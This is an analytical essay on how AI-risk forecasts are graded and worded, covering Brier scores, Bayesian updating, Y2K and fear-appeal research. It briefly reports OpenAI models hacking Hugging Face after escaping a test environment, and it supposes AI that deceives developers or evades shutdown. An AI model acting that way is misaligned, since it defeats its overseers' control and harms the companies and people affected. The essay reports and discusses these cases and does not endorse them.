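The superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives their 2.3% figure. An event with a 2.3% chance sometimes happens, so the result alone doesn't prove them wrong. But *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, looked at 38 questions from the same tournament and found that the superforecasters had also underestimated AI on several standard tests.

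Marcus was responding to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations for how fluids flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names Schmidt as one of the few who expected this. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of that kind was about 2054.

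The two main reviews of AI forecasts reach almost opposite conclusions. By September 2026, five forecasts in the ledger had been settled, and only one, the Olympiad gold, had come true. Todd found that over the previous 18 months superforecasters, AI experts, the public and Todd himself had mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The results differ partly because the ledger records the "loudest" public predictions, and three of its four misses came from heads of AI companies. Todd agrees that these executives were too optimistic, but only slightly. He estimates that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

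People who follow only the most widely publicized forecasts will remember a string of misses, while those who saw the less publicized ones will remember being surprised by how fast AI improved. Forecasts can also be about right. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the top AI score on a very hard mathematics test by the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual top score was 40.7%.

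These results are better evidence of AI's abilities than of its dangers. AI solved famous mathematical problems decades before most researchers expected, without causing any deaths. Rapid progress makes an early date for superintelligence more believable, but it gives people who think superintelligence would be safe no reason to change their minds.

### Why people disagree about the score

Some claims are too vague to score. Amodei has predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. On 1 January 2028, supporters and critics could judge the same AI differently depending on how they read "broadly" and "almost all". To avoid this problem with a similar prediction by Anthropic, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early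 2027?* proposed a precise test of "powerful AI" that both sides could apply. It estimated a chance of about 6% that AI would pass the test in time.

Even a forecast full of numbers can get different grades, depending on the data available and how the results are averaged. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario places 12 months ahead takes about 18. In July, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75%. Their February estimate would already have been 75% if they had averaged over individual predictions instead of categories of prediction.

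The scenario's accuracy also depends on the measure. It was too cautious on revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, as Todd notes. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in real work, and the scenario's figures were more than 100 times too high. Supporters and opponents of the forecast can therefore both cite accurate evidence.

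*AI 2027*'s authors graded their own predictions and had an obvious interest in the result. Their grading is more credible because they had published the predictions in advance and their first grade was unflattering. Most forecasters who miss are less careful. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying expert forecasts in the 1980s because eminent analysts disagreed so completely about where the Cold War was heading. Tetlock found that experts whose predictions failed often said they had been almost right, or just off on the timing. The same may be true of the timing in *AI 2027*, and it would be a fair defence if the authors had said beforehand how late superintelligence could be before they would admit a mistake.

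### The millennium bug and the missing comparison

A forecast can also miss because people heeded it and prevented what it predicted. The Imperial College projection of Covid deaths may be an example. Warnings about the millennium bug are a better-documented one, because people checked what happened where the warnings were ignored.

Estimates of worldwide spending on Y2K repairs range from about $300 billion to $600 billion. The failures in January 2000 were few, though some were serious. A system that processed data from American spy satellites went down. In Sheffield, a hospital computer got the ages of pregnant women wrong and gave more than 150 of them incorrect results about the risk of Down's syndrome.

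Sceptics think most of the money was wasted. Italy started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, but had no more trouble that January. Many schools and small businesses did almost nothing and had little trouble either. Defenders reply that engineers had found dangerous faults when they tested the old custom-built systems in banks and power companies. They add that the places that did little mostly used newer, standard software, which its makers had already corrected. If so, Italy avoided trouble partly because of repairs that others had made.

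Both sides of the Y2K dispute are probably right about different computers. The bank systems needed fixing, while much of the spending elsewhere may have achieved little. But the dispute has lasted a quarter of a century, even with far better evidence than AI forecasters can expect. If one country passed a law that prevented an AI disaster, it might protect every other country too, leaving none to serve as the comparison that Italy provides for Y2K.

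The forecasters want AI companies to pause, but the forecast in their November update applies only if nobody slows development much. If the companies slow down and 2027 passes quietly, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong, although opponents will probably call it wrong. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI forecasting systems, which now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions.

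### Surviving a 10% risk

Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade comes due in 2036. Suppose a listener can't decide between that estimate, taken as exactly 10%, and a sceptic's 0.1%, and considers them equally likely to be correct. If humanity survives, the first estimate gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.9%. Bayes' rule then gives the listener's new confidence in the 10% figure:

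(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.47

Ten years of survival have lowered the listener's estimate from 50% to about 47%. Lowering it to 10% through survival alone would take about 21 such decades, each with the same 10% risk.

Higher estimates over shorter periods are easier to test. One example is the "maybe 20%" chance of severe disruption within a year that wennerberg quotes from Shlegeris. If Shlegeris repeated it every November and no such disruption occurred, the same listener's confidence in his figure would fall to about 10% after ten years, which would be a fair reason to stop believing him.

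Besides survival, events long before the deadline also count as evidence. A forecaster who expects catastrophe usually expects other things first, such as AI that deceives its developers or automates research. If those fail to appear on time, the forecast becomes less plausible, and if they appear early, it becomes more plausible. This is why the *AI 2027* team could learn something from grading its predictions for 2025, even though nobody expected superintelligence that year.

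### The Brier score

Weather forecasters have a standard way to score probabilities, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each forecast, take the stated probability p, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The Brier score is the average over N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, for a score of (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1 for a single question.

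Because the error is squared, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she thinks an event has a 10% chance. If she says 10%, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, where lower is better. If she says zero to avoid looking like an alarmist, it is 0.10, and if she says 50% to get attention, it is 0.25. The public doesn't judge forecasters by this rule, and often rewards them for saying 50% at first but punishes them for it later.

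A forecast can be given a Brier score only if someone states a probability and both sides agree on what would count as the event and by when. Viral forecasts rarely meet these conditions. The story in *AI 2027* can't be scored as a whole, and neither can the dismissal of it as "pure fantasy", but each numerical forecast published alongside the story could be.

Separating skill from luck also takes many questions. If humanity survives to 2036, Hubinger will score 0.01 and the sceptic almost 0, a gap too small to be meaningful on one question. Twenty unrelated predictions for next year, with the same 10% and 0.1% estimates, would be far more informative. If none of the twenty events happened, a listener who started with 50% confidence in the higher estimates would end with only about 11%.

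Forecasters can build a record on such smaller questions, but it may not carry over to large and distant ones. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* makes this point about a test that compares human and AI forecasters. The questions settled so far are mostly short-term ones with plenty of data, while those that depend more on judgement about the distant future have yet to be settled.

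The November update gives probabilities that people can score. Its authors' estimates of the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. If that happens, the 65% forecast will get a Brier score of about 0.12 and the 35% forecast about 0.42, where lower is better. If it doesn't, the scores will be reversed. Neither result would settle which author is the better forecaster.

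## Whether wording can keep the attention and spare the trust

Forecasters can probably protect some of their credibility by giving a number, a range and something people can do about the danger. It is less clear whether a forecast worded that way can still go viral. The best evidence on sharing comes from climate messages, where gloomy wording prompted the most sharing. Much of the other evidence comes from health campaigns and official statistics, because researchers have tested only a few kinds of wording on messages about AI.

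### Fear and something to do about it

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by frightening them. Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, is one of the most widely applied theories of how such messages work, according to *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of warnings about alcohol. In the model, people first judge how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to reach them. They ignore the message if the threat seems small. Otherwise, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they can take it. People who think they can act try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated, while those who think they can't try to control their fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating.

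A viral warning about superintelligence describes an enormous threat and usually gives ordinary readers nothing to do about it, which was Forlini's complaint about Coxon's thread. If Witte is right, some people may have dismissed the thread to control their fear.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest test of such theories, combined 127 articles covering about 27,000 people and compared those who saw a frightening message with those who did not. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. This is a modest effect. A randomly chosen person who saw the message would score higher than a randomly chosen person who did not about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message did nothing.

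Messages worked better when they assured people that they could act and that acting would help, and when they asked for a single action, such as a vaccination, rather than a lasting change of habit. But messages without that assurance did not backfire, and very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones. This is good news for people who write alarming forecasts, though most of the research concerned health, where people can usually protect themselves without new legislation.

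*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes continuing disagreement, with some researchers arguing that fear works only in very rare cases. The disagreement persists partly because few researchers measure what people do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and reports that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured actual vaccination, and it found that the frightening version made no difference.

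Climate researchers have found a similar gap between attention and action. *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reports two studies of climate imagery and concludes that frightening pictures attract attention but generally don't make people feel personally engaged.

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a passage from a literary text. One of the 11, a gloomy account of the consequences of climate change, raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any of the others. But its readers did less of a tedious number-checking task that paid for real trees. It also reduced support for climate policies among people who doubted climate change or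 were unsure about it.

Participants in the sharing experiment agreed to share a tip about eating less meat and dairy, so the result doesn't show that gloomy messages themselves get reposted more. The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to get through, so some participants may have planted less because they ran out of patience. A later contest of the same kind, reported in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, did identify strategies that prompted action.

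The loss of support among doubters is probably the most important finding for AI policy. If AI messages work the same way, a frightening post could spread widely while hardening opposition among the legislators whose votes a bipartisan bill needs most.

### What researchers have tried with AI

The closest AI equivalent is a master's project at the University of Oxford. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Three groups each read an article on catastrophic AI risk, and a control group read none. One article was frightening, one focused on promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

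The frightening article increased people's estimates of the risk and their support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. Among its readers, 9% gave extinction risk the highest possible score, compared with 2% in the control group. But readers found it less credible than the other articles, which is direct evidence that a message about AI can be more persuasive but less trusted.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one raised it slightly more than the frightening one, though the difference could have been chance. Its readers were more likely to think regulation would work, as Witte's model would predict. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

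Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should mostly talk about subjects other than catastrophe. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a pool of 18 and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about human extinction worst. The subject of a message mattered more than its style. The researchers work for campaign groups and think tanks and were recommending a strategy. Their method also only ranks messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked could have persuaded some people.

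One proposed explanation is that people shut out messages about extinction because they dislike reminders of death. This is doubtful, because Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from the same theory about messages that mention death and found support for none of them. A simpler possible explanation is that people know someone who has lost a job.

Describing a real incident may persuade people more than citing expert warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people recorded their reactions to a script. In July the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the consultancy replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the hack, and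 many were horrified. Catastrophic risk now seemed plausible to them. The groups were small and the August script differed in other ways, so the result is promising but not conclusive.

The same groups suggest that people may not need to be afraid to support AI policies. Participants supported six specific policies, including government testing and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" in general.

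A forecaster can also be vivid without naming a year. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which stories about an identifiable victim raised concern slightly more than statistics did, apparently because people found them more vivid. Other changes of style seem to do very little. Hou and colleagues, who found that readers of catastrophic warnings became less confident in safety testing, gave another 718 people ordinary articles about AI. Some versions used humanlike language, such as saying that models "think", and others avoided it. The choice barely affected readers' opinions.

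### Numbers, ranges and vague caveats

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found that the way experts admit uncertainty affects whether it makes them look incompetent, as many fear it will. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, some saw the figure with a numerical range, and some saw it with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated the number and the writers of the report on seven-point scales.

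| What people saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a vague caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to trust in the number or in the writers. The vague caveat lowered trust in the number by a full point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point. In a second experiment, the caveat again lowered trust in the number, but not in the writers. Doubling or halving the width of the range had little effect, perhaps because readers had no way of knowing what counted as a wide range.

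*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of Covid. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. The range slightly reduced trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. A further study of 2,309 people in Britain included projections of future deaths as well as current figures, and ranges again did little to reduce trust. Vague caveats could lower trust in both the number and the source.

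However, Kerr and colleagues mention another Covid study in which people who saw projected deaths as a range trusted scientists less than people who saw one number. An average can also hide differences within the audience. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, 25–49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

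If these findings carry over, some AI forecasters have been hedging in the wrong way. In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note saying that its authors did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, which resembles the vague caveat. Their published probabilities resemble the range. Single words such as "around" or "estimated" seem harmless in these experiments, so a "could" probably reduces trust in a forecaster very little, but it also gives the reader very little information.

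The comparison is imperfect, however, because a range around an unemployment figure shows where the true number probably lies, and statisticians can later find out what it was. The probability of a single catastrophe has no such number, so a range around it might mean that experts disagree, or that the forecaster expects to change the estimate as evidence comes in. Researchers don't seem to have tested how people react to such a range, so an author who uses one should explain what it means.

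### Changing a forecast or admitting a mistake

Forecasters also have to update their forecasts. The most relevant evidence is a small result from an experiment that Kerr and colleagues describe. Some people read an estimate of Britain's economic output with a note that it was "likely to be revised as updated information becomes available", and the note had no effect on trust in the source. This suggests that forecasters can warn of revisions in advance without losing trust, but nobody in the experiment saw an actual revision.

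In survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans in 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner found that playing down the uncertainty in Covid projections could raise support for scientists' advice in the short term, but that a later reversal could cancel the gain or even reduce trust in science. Giving a confident date in an AI forecast involves roughly the same trade-off.

Admitting a mistake may affect people's views of an expert's honesty and competence differently. In 2016 Friederike Hendriks and colleagues in Germany asked people to judge an expert science blogger whose post had a flaw. Readers thought the blogger was more honest and well-meaning if he pointed out the flaw himself than if another expert did, but they did not think he was more expert. A forecaster who publishes a correction might therefore seem honest but still look like a poor forecaster. Seeming honest could help AI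 experts, whom many people already suspect of selling something.

A direct test with AI forecasts would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show people the same forecast in several wordings, ask whether they would share it, then tell them the date had passed without the predicted event and measure how they responded to a new warning from the same person. Half could also see the forecaster admit the mistake. Without such a test, most of the case for careful wording comes from other fields. In the table, "no" means there is no known test.

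| Step in the argument | Tested on AI messages | Tested elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening messages raise concern | Yes | Yes, in health |
| Gloom makes people readier to share | No | Yes, on climate |
| A remedy that seems workable increases support | Partly, as a correlation in one experiment | Yes, in health |
| A numerical range costs the source little trust | No | Mostly, with official and Covid figures |
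| A vague caveat costs more trust than a range | No | Yes, with the same kinds of figures |
| Admitting a mistake makes an expert seem more honest | No | Yes, with a science blogger |
| A conditional warning keeps its author's credibility | No | No |

### One claim written three ways

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, meaning at least a million deaths, within ten years. The researcher could write it in any of these ways (all the numbers are invented):

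- A bare date: "AI could kill millions of people by 2036."
- A probability with a range: "There is about a 10% chance that an AI system outside its developer's control will kill at least a million people by the end of 2036. Other careful forecasters say anything from 2% to 30%."
- A conditional: "If independent evaluators find by the end of 2028 that an AI system can break out of a secured test environment and avoid shutdown for a week, the government should block the training of stronger systems until developers can contain them."

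| Wording | Likely reach | What would count as a miss | How the author can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare date | Widest | Strictly nothing, because of "could"; to most people, a quiet 2036 | By moving the date, which looks like a retreat |
| Probability with a range | Less, though the number is easy to quote | No single outcome, but a poor score over many such forecasts | By changing the figure and giving the reason |
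| Conditional | Probably least | A harmless escape, or a catastrophe with no escape first | By changing the test before a system meets it |

The estimates of reach are inferences. Undated warnings have gone viral too, and a probability can spread widely alongside a message that is already popular. Coxon's thread had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), and Hubinger's "more than 10%" spread around the world with it. The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* introduced the story with both Coxon's phrase and the fact that a colleague had put a probability on it. But the thread had already spread by then, and it is hard to say how far the number would have spread alone.

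A probability also helps people decide what to do. Students in LeClerc and Joslyn's study made better decisions about salting roads when they saw the probability of freezing. A legislator who would act on a 5% risk but not on a 1% risk can't tell from the word "could" whether to act.

The conditional version looks like a different claim, but it can express the same belief. Suppose the researcher sees a 40% chance that evaluators will find such an escape by the end of 2028. If they do, the researcher would put the chance of catastrophe by 2036 at 22%, and if they don't, at 2%. The overall probability is then

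0.4 × 22% + 0.6 × 2% = 8.8% + 1.2% = 10%.

If 2028 ends without an escape, the researcher's estimate falls from 10% to 2%. Critics may still say that the researcher raised a false alarm, but the original forecast included this change, so it is harder to present as an embarrassed postponement. The deadline also comes eight years earlier, while people still remember the warning. These advantages depend on publishing the 40%, the 22% and the 2%. An author who gives only the "if" statement, without probabilities, hasn't said how likely the danger is and can hardly ever be wrong.

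Conditional warnings also address the problem of efficacy, because they come with an action. The Engagious groups liked specific measures and responded to a real incident, and a conditional warning calls for a specific measure once an incident occurs. But nobody has compared conditional warnings with the other forms, and an ordinary reader still can't do much except write to a legislator.

The hard part is choosing the condition. Suppose someone had written in 2025 that Congress should act if an AI system broke out of a test environment and hacked a real company. OpenAI's models met that condition in the summer of 2026, but opponents could have replied that the incident didn't count, because OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards. A better condition would have specified whether safeguards had to be on and who would decide whether it had been met. The choice of who decides matters because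 a company that dislikes the consequence has a reason not to look for the evidence. A condition can also be met too late for a response to help. Suppose the condition is that a system can avoid shutdown for a week. The first system to meet it might also be able to avoid shutdown for good.

### When the caveats fall off

One objection to relying on careful wording is that it gets lost in reposting. The headline of Comic Sands' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns AI 'Could Kill Us' This Decade* (2026), like the Common Dreams report, left out the AI developers whose belief Coxon was relaying. Reposts preserve numbers better, but not always their dates. In paddo's summary, Hubinger's estimate for the decade to 2036 became "over 10% this decade", which many readers will take to mean by 2030. If nothing has happened by then, some of them will think Hubinger was wrong, even though his forecast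 runs for another six years.

Authors can make the damage less likely by putting the probability inside the claim. Someone who quotes "a 10% chance that AI kills a million people by 2036" has to cut into the phrase to lose the probability, whereas a caveat in the next sentence is lost if the quotation stops before it. Titles also get repeated without the caveats in the text, as happened with the year in *AI 2027*. Conditional claims are the easiest to distort. Without its "if", the example above becomes a demand to block new AI systems now, which the researcher would then have to deny making.

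However, the public is only one audience. A Senate aide preparing a hearing or another researcher can look up the original. David Sencer might have welcomed such a record after the 1976 swine flu programme. He had refused to give a probability, so he could not later point to a page saying that a pandemic was less likely than not.

This reply is an inference from cases, and there is some evidence against it. Experts who can see that a forecaster said 10% may still hold it against them when the event doesn't happen, like the judges and lawyers whom Caviola and colleagues studied. Opponents can also search a record for mistakes. But without one, a forecaster's defence depends on what people remember, which is likely to be the headline.

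Conditional wording may work best in a bill, though it probably does worst on social media. Laws take the form of a condition and a consequence, as in the bill that would let the commerce secretary suspend a model posing an imminent catastrophic risk. A forecaster who specifies what evidence would show such a risk, and who should judge it, gives legislators part of the text they need.
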